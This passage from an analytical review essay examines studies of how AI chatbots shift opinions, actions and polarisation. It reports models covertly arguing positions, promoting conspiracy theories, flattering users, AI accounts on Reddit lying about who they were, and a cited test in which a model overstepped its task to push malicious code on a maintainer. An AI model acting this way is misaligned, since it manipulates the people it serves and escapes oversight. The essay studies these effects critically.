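In the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions some weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned left or right depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, someone typed "In my view" and the AI added that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment, which bans cruel and unusual punishment.

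People who wrote with the AI moved towards its position from the opinions they had held weeks earlier, while the control group didn't. The researchers warned some people about the AI's bias before they wrote and told others straight afterwards, but neither measure reduced the shift. One of the researchers, Mor Naaman, told Scientific American that "nothing helped" (*AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*).

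About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced. If they had adopted the AI's position because they thought it was neutral, learning about its bias should have made them more doubtful. The failure of the warnings is therefore some evidence against deference, though participants may not have paid them much attention. The result fits better with the idea that the AI's reasons persuaded people, since the argument about the Eighth Amendment is equally strong whether or not its source is biased. It also fits the idea that people persuaded themselves.

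### Can people persuade themselves by writing?

Psychologists have long observed that stating a view can lead people to hold it, which they call self-persuasion. In a typical experiment, students write arguments for a policy they oppose, such as higher tuition fees, and afterwards rate the policy more favorably. Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the 2026 study, mentioned three possible mechanisms to Dolan. If Ruth wrote a paragraph in favor of ranked-choice voting, they would work like this:

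- **Cognitive dissonance:** she feels uncomfortable about having written something she doesn't believe, so she adjusts her view to match.
- **Self-perception:** she isn't sure what she thinks, looks at what she wrote, and infers that she must be in favor.
- **Biased scanning:** looking for reasons on one side brings them to mind more easily, so they count for more when she rates the system.

The first two apply only if Ruth expressed the view herself. The third requires only that she think about one side, and it closely resembles Zaller and Feldman's account of why survey answers vary.

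Much of the older evidence came from small experiments. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated one that originally had ten people per group, using 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. Some students wrote arguments for a policy they opposed, while others wrote about something neutral. The experimenters reminded some of those arguing for the policy that they were free to refuse, and simply told others to begin.

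Dissonance theory predicts that the students who felt free to refuse would change their views more, because they couldn't say they had to write what they did. But having a choice made no significant difference. Students who had freely agreed to argue for the policy supported it more afterwards than those who wrote about something neutral. Sleegers still sees this as support for the core of the theory, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*. Vaidis says the results call into question whether experiments of this type are robust evidence for the theory.

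Arguing for a view can evidently shift people's ratings, but it is less clear that writing causes the shift. The students with the neutral topic had no reason to think of arguments for higher fees. They might have shifted just as much if they had thought of those arguments without writing them down.

### Does self-persuasion explain the autocomplete results?

Self-persuasion would explain why suggestions had more effect than a list. It is harder to use it to explain why people who accepted no suggestions also shifted, since they didn't adopt the AI's wording. However, they may have written its ideas in their own words.

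*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) found signs that writing with AI can change the writer's view. The researchers had 19 people write about social media with a biased assistant, then played back each session and asked what the writer had been thinking. Suggestions often arrived before people had worked out what to say, so they switched from thinking of ideas to judging the AI's. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another said that misinformation and hate speech would not have come to mind without the assistant. Participants still felt in control, because they could always reject or edit the text.

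The researchers also analyzed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the favorable one wrote more about connecting with people around the world. The more suggestions people saw on a topic, the more they wrote about it, even after the researchers accounted for text copied from the AI. This may be partly because the assistant continued what people had already begun to write. But people were randomly assigned to an assistant, so the difference between the two groups shows that the suggestions influenced what they wrote about.

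Someone who rejects the AI's sentence could therefore make the same point herself and be persuaded by it. But two of the people interviewed disliked the assistant's position and wrote against it. If writing a view makes people adopt it, those who argue back should move away from the AI's position. The debate experiment by Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues is also hard to explain by self-persuasion, because people who defended their own view against a chatbot at first moved further towards the other side than people who argued for that side.

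A simpler explanation may be that suggestions affect which reasons people think about. Bhat and colleagues estimate that people spent at least 37 to 42 seconds of a roughly four-minute task evaluating suggestions. Someone who has just thought about bullying and addiction may give social media a lower rating whether she copied the AI's sentence, rephrased it or rejected it. This explanation is close to biased scanning, but doesn't require her to write anything in favor of the AI's position.

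Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new information or arguments fully explain the AI's influence. They reason that convincing arguments would have changed people's writing gradually, but it leaned towards the AI's view from the first sentence. This is weak evidence, because the first suggestion could already contain a good argument. It also doesn't rule out that the suggestions reminded people of reasons they already knew.

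Dolan reports that Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects. A later survey could help show whether the suggestions did more than briefly bring certain reasons to mind.

Researchers could test the role of writing more directly by showing everyone the same AI suggestions, then randomly assigning people to argue for the suggested view, argue against it, or only rate how clear the suggestions are. If writing itself persuades people, those who argue for the view should move toward it most, and those who argue against it should move toward it least or even move away from it.

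### When belief changes but posts don't

People can also change their belief without expressing the change. In their 2026 study of AI that promotes conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues ran one experiment with 1,272 Americans who were unsure about a theory. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5.2 argued for or against the theory. Participants rated their belief and wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share each post.

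Claude, Gemini and Grok raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points on average when promoting them, and lowered it by 17 to 25 points when debunking them. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote the theories, it mostly refused or argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points.

Debunking changed what people would post much more than promotion did. After debunking, the share of people who would probably post in support of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. After promotion by Claude or Grok, the share who would post in support rose by about 9 points, which could be due to chance. Promotion by Gemini produced no detectable change.

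GPT-5.2's refusals exaggerate this contrast when all the conversations are combined. In the conversations where the model argued as instructed, debunking still moved posts about three times as far as promotion did. The gap was just as large among people whose belief rating hadn't moved towards the AI's position. Some of them may have changed their minds in a way the slider didn't measure. Others may have found the theory as plausible as before but learned enough to be wary of posting about it.

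Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about sharing something that might be false, partly because it could damage their reputation. Someone whose belief in a chemtrails theory has risen from 50 to 70 may well prefer not to tell her friends. Many people's first posts may also have leaned towards the theory already, leaving less room for them to become more supportive.

The researchers argue that demand effects can't explain the gap between beliefs and posts. Promotion raised belief ratings but had little effect on what people would share, although participants had as much reason to please the researchers on one measure as on the other. Their argument assumes the pressure was equal. People who thought that academics disapprove of conspiracy theories might have felt more exposed writing a post than moving a slider, and written more carefully as a result.

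Promotion also may not have created lasting beliefs. In the first of the study's four experiments, it raised belief by 13.6 points. The researchers then revealed that the AI might have lied and had another AI rebut its false claims, and belief fell to about 6 points below where it had started. The new beliefs may have depended on those claims, or participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers now expected.

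### What moved, and what the studies could add

Expression and belief can each move without the other, and they can also move together. Röttger and colleagues' writers approved text that overstated their views, while many of the people whom AI persuaded of a conspiracy theory seem to have kept it out of their posts. With biased suggestions, both writing and reported opinions moved towards the AI. Each study would need different additions to show more:

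| Study | What moved | What would show more |
|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | The impression that the text gave of the writer | A second rating from writers after they approve the AI's paragraph, and a third a month later |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Writing and reported opinion | A rating some weeks before the task and another some weeks after it |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Writing and reported opinion | A delayed rating, and a group that sees the arguments while writing but can't insert them |
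| Costello and colleagues | Belief in both directions, and posts mainly after debunking | A control group that discusses something else, and new posts and ratings a month later |

All four could also ask people to write about the issue again a month later, without AI. If Ruth's unaided paragraph is as lukewarm as her rating of 60, she never came to share the chatbot's enthusiasm. If she calls ranked-choice voting essential and rates it at 80, her view has probably changed as well as her wording, though the researchers would need a control group to know whether the AI's paragraph contributed.

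## Do the changes show in behaviour and everyday use?

Ratings, reasons and mock social media posts take almost no effort and no money, so even a slight wish to be polite may be enough for Ruth to move a slider from 40 to 60. If she signs a petition for ranked-choice voting under her own name, or gives part of her pay to the group behind it, that wish has to outweigh the bother or the money. Actions also avoid the problem of shifting scales. Ruth may read "60" differently after the conversation, but that doesn't affect the record of whether she signed.

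Actions are an imperfect test of belief because belief is only one of their causes. Suppose a chatbot talks to Lena and Omar about the petition. Lena opposes it and rates it 2 out of 7. After the conversation she rates it 4, but she doesn't sign because she is now merely undecided. Omar already rated it 6, but nobody had asked him to sign. He still rates it 6 afterwards, and he signs. Someone who looked only at the ratings would conclude that the chatbot had persuaded Lena and had no effect on Omar, while someone who looked only at the signatures would conclude the opposite.

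### Signatures and donations

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments that measured both ratings and actions, with 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, including one for seats in parliament to match how people vote. Participants rated the petition and the organisation behind it on seven-point scales. They then talked for about seven minutes with a model instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. A control group instead discussed a neutral topic, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners.

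Everyone then gave their ratings again and had the chance to sign. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation, and submitted the form. The table shows how much more the treatment group did than the control group:

| Action | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
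| Directed charity money to the organisation rather than elsewhere | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
| Donated from their own bonus | +8 pence | – |
| Clicked to raise money, up to 100 times | +2.3 clicks | – |

The effects on signing are large and match or exceed many of those found in earlier experiments with face-to-face canvassing and messaging campaigns, although those studies varied widely. The effect on clicking is much less certain, because it could be due to chance when the researchers exclude a petition about child poverty. The donations were small, as they were when Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with professional fundraisers.

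Some people may still have signed just to be agreeable, since only the treatment group had just spent seven minutes with a chatbot urging them to sign. People are less likely to do this when they have to give a real organisation their email address than when they only move a slider, but it's still possible.

### Do the most convincing conversations get the most signatures?

If people sign because the chatbot has changed their minds, the versions that raise support most should also collect the most signatures. The first experiment combined five models with three kinds of instructions to make 15 versions. The second compared eight sets of instructions. Some relied on facts, others on feelings or on getting people to commit themselves, and one let the model combine all these approaches.

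For each version, the researchers estimated the effects on support and on signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, and neither differed detectably from zero.

Self-reported learning was also strongly correlated with gains in support for the petition, but not with signing it. In the first experiment, the correlations across versions were 0.87 for support and −0.15 for signing, and the second experiment gave almost the same figures. Instructions to provide facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations in the first experiment, compared with 0.07 for a random mix of other instructions, but the two raised signing by about the same amount (12 and 13 percentage points). In the second, the factual instructions produced the fewest extra signatures of all eight sets, 16.2 points against 23.7 for the combined set.

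The researchers conclude that AI changes attitudes and behaviour by different mechanisms. The comparison of instructions supports this fairly well, because the researchers assigned the instructions at random. The two near-zero correlations support it much less than they seem to, because they are based on only 15 versions in the first experiment and eight in the second. By a standard calculation, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.47 to 0.55 in the first and from −0.60 to 0.79 in the second. Both results are consistent with a fairly strong link between changing minds and getting signatures.

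Even those ranges are too narrow, because they were calculated as if each version's effect were known exactly. In the first experiment, each version had only about 430 participants, so its estimated effect on signing could be off by several percentage points. Such errors tend to hide a correlation. In the second experiment, the versions differed little in how many signatures they produced, which also makes a correlation hard to detect.

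The link with learning is firmer. By the same calculation, the correlation between learning and support in the first experiment was at least 0.64, while the correlation between learning and signing was at most about 0.39. However, people gave their ratings and reported their learning in the same survey, so they may have scored both higher after a conversation they liked, even if it taught them nothing.

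These correlations also compare versions of the chatbot, not individual people. Suppose one version leads 20 people in 100 to raise their rating and another leads 10, while each produces 10 extra signatures. The first version raises more ratings but gets no more signatures, yet under both versions every extra signature could have come from someone whose rating rose. So a correlation of zero across versions can't show that Ruth's signature had nothing to do with her new rating.

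### Acting on a belief one already had

A better clue comes from comparing prior supporters, who had rated the petition above 5 out of 7 at the start, with everyone else. Ratings rose mainly among the others, while the extra signatures came mainly from prior supporters, so there were many people like Lena and many like Omar.

Someone who starts at 7 has no room to go up, which could make supporters' ratings look more stable than their views were. The researchers checked for this and found it didn't explain the pattern. They compare the pattern with the distinction political scientists make between persuasion, which changes people's minds, and mobilisation, which gets people who already agree to act.

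Signing a petition after a conversation with a chatbot is weak evidence that the signer's belief has changed. It is most informative when the signer had opposed the petition. If Lena gave the petition a low rating of 2, talked with the chatbot and then signed, she must either have changed her mind or had some other strong reason to sign. Researchers could report how many opponents signed and whether those signers' ratings also rose.

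Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, found a similar pattern in people's spending. In July 2026 they surveyed about 4,000 Americans. Some learned the past rate of inflation, some talked with an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and their finances, and some did both. The assistant generally recommended cutting back, and this advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending. But the conversations did little to change people's understanding of economic concepts or their explanations of why inflation happens.

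The researchers suggest that households may know what will happen to prices without knowing what to do about it. If so, the assistant gave people a plan more than it changed their beliefs about the economy. People may also have deferred to it. Either way, a researcher who saw only the spending could easily have concluded that the conversation had changed what people thought about inflation.

When Costello and colleagues had AI promote conspiracy theories, people believed the theories more, but what they were willing to post hardly changed.

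### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In all these experiments, the researchers arranged the conversation and its subject. Kalla instead studied what happens when the argument is hidden in everyday use of a chatbot. Over eight weeks, 3,160 people took part in one of three randomly assigned groups:

- One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally.
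- A second group used an ordinary chatbot.
- A third group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

The covert chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. If the groups were about equal in size, chance alone could plausibly produce a difference as small as 0.034.

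The third group's result shows that people in this study could be persuaded on this policy, so the covert chatbot didn't fail because their views were fixed. It must have failed because of how much argument people saw, how the chatbot presented it, or how long the effects lasted.

The amount of argument probably matters most. Most people seldom ask a chatbot about economic policy. If the subject came up twice in eight weeks, for a few sentences each time, people in the group may have encountered less argument than someone does in one nine-minute debate. In that case, we can learn from the study how rare political persuasion would be in ordinary use, but little about how it would affect someone who encountered it often.

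People may also pay less attention to an argument made in passing. Someone getting help with a budget spreadsheet may skip a remark about tariffs, whereas a participant in a debate has to read the other side's case to reply.

Secrecy may have weakened the arguments themselves. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intent made it less persuasive. In the experiment, which involved 1,500 people in the UK, some participants saw the chatbot's actual instructions before the conversation, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. Openness alone is therefore unlikely to have made Kalla's open conversation so effective.

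But hiding an aim can also restrict what a chatbot writes. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had people choose an e-book to receive, using a chatbot or a search engine, without telling them that some of the books were there to be promoted. The chatbot steered people's choices, but less effectively when it had to conceal its intent than when it promoted books openly. The two findings are compatible, because a warning makes readers more careful and a chatbot told to be discreet makes a weaker argument. Kalla's covert chatbot had to be discreet for eight weeks.

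Finally, small effects may fade before they can add up. Suppose each week's covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.017 standard deviations, and half of the total effect faded before the next week's arguments. The total would level off at 0.034, the figure Kalla found, even if the arguments continued for another year.

This kind of build-up is very hard to measure. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of one short article or video clip can last up to a week. But they estimated that an experiment would need an unrealistic number of participants to detect the combined effect of several doses of partisan media. Kalla's result makes a large build-up unlikely under the conditions studied, but it can't rule out a small one, which could still matter if millions of people used the same biased chatbot.

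Timing may also exaggerate the contrast. If Kalla measured attitudes soon after the open conversation, part of the 0.36 would have faded later. In most of the policy-opinion follow-ups described earlier, between a third and three-fifths of the effect remained after about a month. That would reduce 0.36 to between about 0.12 and 0.22, still several times the covert effect.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations. This is a reasonable conclusion about how often people will have such conversations, but it isn't a reason to think that earlier studies mismeasured their effects, since the open conversation in this study also had a large effect.

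The study also compared a covertly persuasive chatbot with an ordinary one. If ordinary chatbots lean a particular way on economic policy, both groups encountered that slant, so the comparison can't measure its effect.

### Why is there so little sign of it in everyday life?

In 2026, several writers asked why AI seems so persuasive in experiments but has had so little visible effect elsewhere. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no sign that AI affected the US midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90% of it on the Republican side, but the Republicans lost heavily and the polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns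 spread.

The election results are weak evidence. Most of that money paid for pictures and video, while the experiments are about conversation. Polls can also be wrong for many reasons, and no one can know how the Republicans would have done without the ads.

A chatbot that canvasses by text message could be as persuasive as the one in the 2024 election experiment and still make almost no difference if few voters reply. Tadepalli reports that in one campaign only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, or 1,700 of every 100,000. If the chatbot changed the voting intention of one in 25 of those who replied, the rate David Rand estimated for Americans in the experiment, it would have gained 68 votes.

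In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Ben Tappin, one of the researchers behind the petition experiments, argues that a message's effect on a population depends on how many people it reaches as well as how far it moves each of them. He says most studies measure only the second. The petition researchers accept that this applies to their own results, since they paid people to talk with the AI.

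In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) likewise considers attention the main obstacle. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving would be useful to a campaign but would hardly transform politics.

Tadepalli adds that experiments are "easy-mode persuasion" because people who sign up for them volunteer their attention, tend to trust the AI and may not hold their views very strongly. But in the large UK experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, people who were free to stop early continued for seven turns on average. People seem willing to continue a conversation once it has started, so keeping their attention is probably easier than getting them to start.

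Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, describes some evidence on the other side. Researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum. The accounts, which used GPT-4o, ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing people's minds. Their posts also included lies, such as a claim to be a trauma counsellor. The researchers had not paid the forum's users or told them they were in a study.

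This shows that AI can persuade people outside a survey, but not that it can get the attention of people who aren't interested. Users of that forum post their opinions to hear counterarguments, so they had already chosen to listen. Linch gives more weight to the general lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and rates current AI somewhere between a typical person and a typical professional at persuasion in the broad sense.

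In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) nonetheless argues that AI could soon exceed the best human persuaders, which could leave people with false beliefs at a time when good judgment matters most. A lack of effects in 2026 does little to answer this concern, which is about models that don't exist yet.

Influence also doesn't require a mass audience. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a research summary by the UK AI Security Institute, describes a test in which a model went beyond its task and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. It also lists reports of extremist groups using AI to recruit and of state-linked workers using it to build false identities. The institute notes that these cases don't show how effective the influence is. Election results wouldn't show its effect either,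 because it may only need to work on one recruit or one careless maintainer.

A lack of attention seems the better explanation for the missing effects on elections. It fits the low reply rate and Kalla's eight weeks, and it doesn't require the laboratory effects to be false. But it explains only why AI has persuaded so few people, and leaves open what happens to those who do listen. A voter who asks a chatbot about ranked ballots the night before a referendum is giving it her full attention, as Ruth did. Repeating Kalla's experiment during a referendum campaign, and recording how often the issue came up in each person's chats, would help to show whether covert argument is weak or just rare.

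## Do chatbots move opinion the way deliberation does?

In most of the persuasion experiments, researchers told the chatbot which side to argue. Ruth might instead ask an ordinary chatbot to help her work out what she thinks about ranked-choice voting. Her opinion could still move, even though nobody chose a direction for it. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested whether conversations like this move opinion the way deliberative polls do.

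The study used 65 questions from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. Twenty-nine were about taxes, benefits, climate and energy, and elections, including three on using ranked-choice voting in local, state and congressional elections. The other 36 came from a forum on how AI chatbots should behave, including how human-like they should be.

The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans online and assigned each one of 12 topics. Participants rated proposals on that topic from 0 to 10, talked with one of six models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1), and rated the proposals again. Three-quarters discussed their topic, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest formed a control group that talked about travel. Participants could edit a ready-made opening message that asked the model to be their "discussion partner". The researchers' only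 instruction to the model in these discussions was to keep its name secret.

For each question, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change after the conversations with the average change in the original poll. The two tended to go together, both for the political questions (p = 0.02) and for the questions about chatbots (p = 0.01). A p-value of 0.02 means that if there were no real connection, chance would produce one at least this strong about 2% of the time. In the control group they found no sign of a connection (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26).

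They conclude that discussing the topic caused the match with the polls. That is probably right, since talking about travel seems unlikely to move opinions on corporate tax in the same direction as a weekend of deliberation. But the control group had only about 85 people per topic, compared with about 255 in the discussion group, so its averages were less precise and a weak connection to the polls would have been easier to miss.

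About 44% of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. The six models had much the same influence, although participants rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most qualities, such as how accurate and enjoyable it was. But with only about 43 people per model on each topic, the experiment could have missed small or moderate differences between models.

### A fair procedure as a standard

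Suppose the chatbot moves Ruth from 40 to 60 on ranked-choice voting. Whether that influence was good seems to depend on whether ranked-choice voting is a good idea, and people disagree about that. Hewitt and colleagues try to avoid this problem by judging how opinions change instead of where they end up. People who disagree about voting systems might still agree that a deliberative poll is a fair way to form an opinion about them.

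The researchers give three reasons to trust such a poll. It doesn't favor a political side in advance, participants learn facts and hear from people they disagree with, and those who change their minds do so mainly because they recognize reasons they accept. If a chatbot moves opinion much as such a poll does, its influence is probably of the better kind, unless something else counts against it.

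In the blog post *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge that this assumes opinions in deliberative polls change mainly because of information, reflection and discussion. The evidence from Manchester and Europolis showed that this assumption is plausible but poorly established. If participants were partly following the organisers' outlook, a chatbot with the same outlook would also match the polls.

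The three researchers add several cautions of their own:

- Someone has to choose what goes into a poll's briefing material, and nobody can do that from a wholly neutral position.
- A different random sample of citizens might have changed their minds in other ways.
- Polls go out of date. The researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed too much since the last poll.
- A chatbot might do better than a poll, for example by giving people accurate information that the poll lacked. It would be wrong to mark it down for moving opinion the other way.
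- A chatbot could move people in the "right" direction with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side.

For these reasons, they don't want companies to train models to match the polls, and they don't consider a perfect match ideal. They would worry about a model whose influence was unrelated or opposite to that of the polls.

This makes the benchmark more useful for raising concerns about a chatbot than for certifying it. A chatbot can match the direction of a deliberative poll by chance, without giving anyone an opportunity to deliberate. The blog post suggests that companies could publish the result as confirmation that a new model doesn't influence people in ways that conflict with democratic deliberation, but a match in direction isn't enough to support that claim.

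The researchers also plan to test new models on simulated users, and to run an experiment with people only when the simulation shows something unusual. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) gives a reason to be wary of this plan. It compared how people and AI-simulated personas changed their answers after reading the same balanced information. Personas from all five models did not change their answers the way people did, especially on content related to people's identity.

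### What matching averages can hide

Suppose ten people start at 5. A deliberative poll would move all of them to 6, while a chatbot would move five to 9 and five to 3. The average rises by one point in both cases, so the benchmark would count this as a match, although the chatbot has split the group. Hewitt and colleagues partly guard against this by checking subgroups defined by party and by initial attitudes, and the connection with the polls held within these groups.

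A positive correlation doesn't guarantee that opinions moved in the same direction. If the polls raised support for three proposals by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 points, and the chatbot lowered it by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the correlation would be perfect, because the chatbot's reductions shrank at a constant rate as the polls' gains grew. Researchers therefore need to look at the questions individually, as Hewitt and colleagues recommend when a question shows a large difference.

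The 65 questions also provide less evidence than 65 independent questions would. Someone who warms to ranked-choice voting for local elections will probably warm to it for state elections too, so the three questions on it provide little more evidence than one would.

The participants and circumstances also differed. The polls brought together random samples of citizens, while the experiment used people who had signed up to take online surveys. Some of them answered questions from six years earlier. More than half of the questions were about chatbots, which are far more familiar now than they were in 2023. People deciding how chatbots should behave may also respond differently to a chatbot than to other citizens.

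The study's most important limitation for telling belief from wording is that it measured neither knowledge nor reasons, so it can't show whether people were persuaded by reasons or deferred to the chatbot. The researchers did ask people to explain in writing any change in their views. Scoring those explanations would be a start, but participants would also have to take a knowledge test before and after the conversation, or rate the considerations used to calculate the Deliberative Reason Index.

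### How much did individual people change?

Individual answers changed by an average of 0.94 points on the political questions and 1.30 points on those about chatbots, equivalent to about 9 and 13 points on a 100-point scale. These figures include the ordinary variation in people's answers, so they aren't comparable to the similar changes found in experiments where the AI was trying to persuade.

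The average size of a change ignores its direction. If Ruth goes from 4 to 5 and Omar goes from 7 to 6, the group's average hasn't moved, but the average size of the change is 1. Random ups and downs that cancel out in the group's average therefore still raise the average size of the change. Suppose each person's view is steady, but their answers vary randomly around it with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Two answers from the same person will then differ by about 0.9 points on average, even if nobody has changed their mind.

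The wobble in this study was probably smaller than that, because people gave their second answer soon after the first and could remember it. Hewitt and colleagues also found significantly more change in the discussion group than in the control group, so wobble can't account for all of it. But 0.94 and 1.30 are totals, and only the excess over the control group's change is evidence of an effect. The figure for questions about chatbots may be larger partly because people's opinions on them are less settled, as Converse's work would suggest.

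### People didn't move closer together

The conversations with AI differed most clearly from the polls in how far apart people's opinions ended up. Hewitt and colleagues measured this spread as the standard deviation of the answers to each question. The polls had reduced it by 0.13 points, but after the conversations it was 0.11 points higher for the political questions and 0.10 points higher for those about chatbots. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican had fallen by 0.31 points in the polls. After the conversations it was 0.03 points wider, which could easily be due to chance.

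It is uncertain whether the conversations increased the spread of opinion. The spread rose significantly from before the conversation to after it (p < 0.01), but the difference from the control group was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), so some of the rise might have happened whatever people talked about. The rise was also small. If the standard deviation began at 3 points, an increase of 0.11 would be less than 4%. It is safer to conclude that the conversations did not bring people's opinions closer together, and may have pushed them slightly apart.

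That isn't necessarily a fault, since people can understand an issue better and still disagree, as Lena's group did. But anyone who values deliberation partly because it narrows political divisions should want to know why the conversations didn't narrow them.

### No opponents in the room

Ruth's chatbot doesn't vote, and nobody in her conversation has to live with the result. In a deliberative poll, she would meet people who wanted the opposite and hear why. Meeting real opponents may also change how she feels about the other side. Yu (2026), in *Affective Depolarization and Democratic Resilience in Anonymous Cross-Partisan Conversations*, analysed 319 unmoderated online conversations between people from different political camps. Friendly exchanges were more common than hostile ones. Curiosity tended to come early, and people then tended to reveal their politics and vulnerabilities. This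 openness was linked to later signs of closeness. A chatbot can ask curious questions, but it has no political past of its own to reveal. The study shows only the order in which these things happened, and it concerns relations between people, not their views on policy.

Feelings can change while opinions stay the same. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), Kim, Seckin and colleagues had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot that posed as a supporter of one party. The researchers randomly assigned whether the chatbot posed as a supporter of the participant's own party or the other one, and whether it agreed with the participant.

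The researchers compared each group with people whose chatbot posed as an ally who agreed with them. Talking with an opponent who agreed reduced the gap between how warmly people felt towards the two parties by 5.3 points, and the gap they saw between the parties on the issue by 9.6 points. Talking with an ally who disagreed reduced these gaps by 3.1 and 4.6 points. But participants' own positions didn't become detectably more moderate or more extreme in any group, even when the chatbot posed as an opponent who disagreed. At least four weeks later, nearly all of the effects had disappeared.

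Other experiments suggest that a chatbot can moderate people's positions if it presents the other side firmly enough. In the debate study by Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, people who defended their view against an opposing chatbot moved further towards the other side than people who defended it in an essay, although only 58 people in the study wrote essays. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes an experiment by Walter that instructed GPT-4o to encourage moderate views on a divisive American issue. Six minutes of conversation reduced polarisation, and a weaker effect remained a month later.

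Human opponents therefore don't seem to be essential. The ordinary chatbots in DeliberationBench may have lacked the opponents' arguments, which a poll participant can hardly avoid hearing but a chatbot may mention only in passing.

### Flattery by the model

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have been sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear, but say their analysis doesn't confirm this. The suspicion is reasonable because Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

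Flattery from a chatbot can make opinions more extreme. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people in all, on gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Some participants talked with a chatbot instructed to affirm their views, others talked with one instructed to challenge them, and a control group talked about something unrelated. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the flattering chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points, while the challenging one made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme.

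In the third experiment, some chatbots supplied facts and others only agreed or disagreed. The flattering chatbot made attitudes more extreme than the challenging one only when both used facts. People were apparently responding to the one-sided selection of evidence rather than to the praise. They also tended to see the flattering chatbot as unbiased, so they had little reason to discount what it told them.

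Unlike the chatbots in DeliberationBench, however, these had instructions to flatter. Rathje and colleagues also tested GPT-4o without instructions, and it didn't make attitudes significantly more extreme.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against blaming ordinary flattery. In the study, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to invest, how much to share with a stranger, or how far to support an economic policy. They first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either straight away, after talking with an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or after talking with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

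The ordinary chatbot flattered people, in that 62% of the considerations it raised, on average, supported the way they were already leaning. Yet it brought the decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. With the more flattering chatbot, 77% of the considerations were supportive, and the effect was only 0.03 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the ordinary chatbot would push people apart.

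Conlon and Schwardmann think the information in the answers outweighed the flattery. Someone who leans towards investing has probably already thought of the reasons for it, so one reason against it that they hadn't considered can matter more than several familiar ones in favor. This explanation fits their finding that the ordinary chatbot also made people more accurate on tasks with a correct answer.

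If the same holds for political opinions, flattery could explain why the conversations in DeliberationBench narrowed differences of opinion less than the polls did, but flattery alone wouldn't explain an increase in those differences. However, most of the 30 tasks had nothing to do with politics, and people may be quicker to accept a reason they had overlooked when it concerns an investment than when it concerns voter identification.

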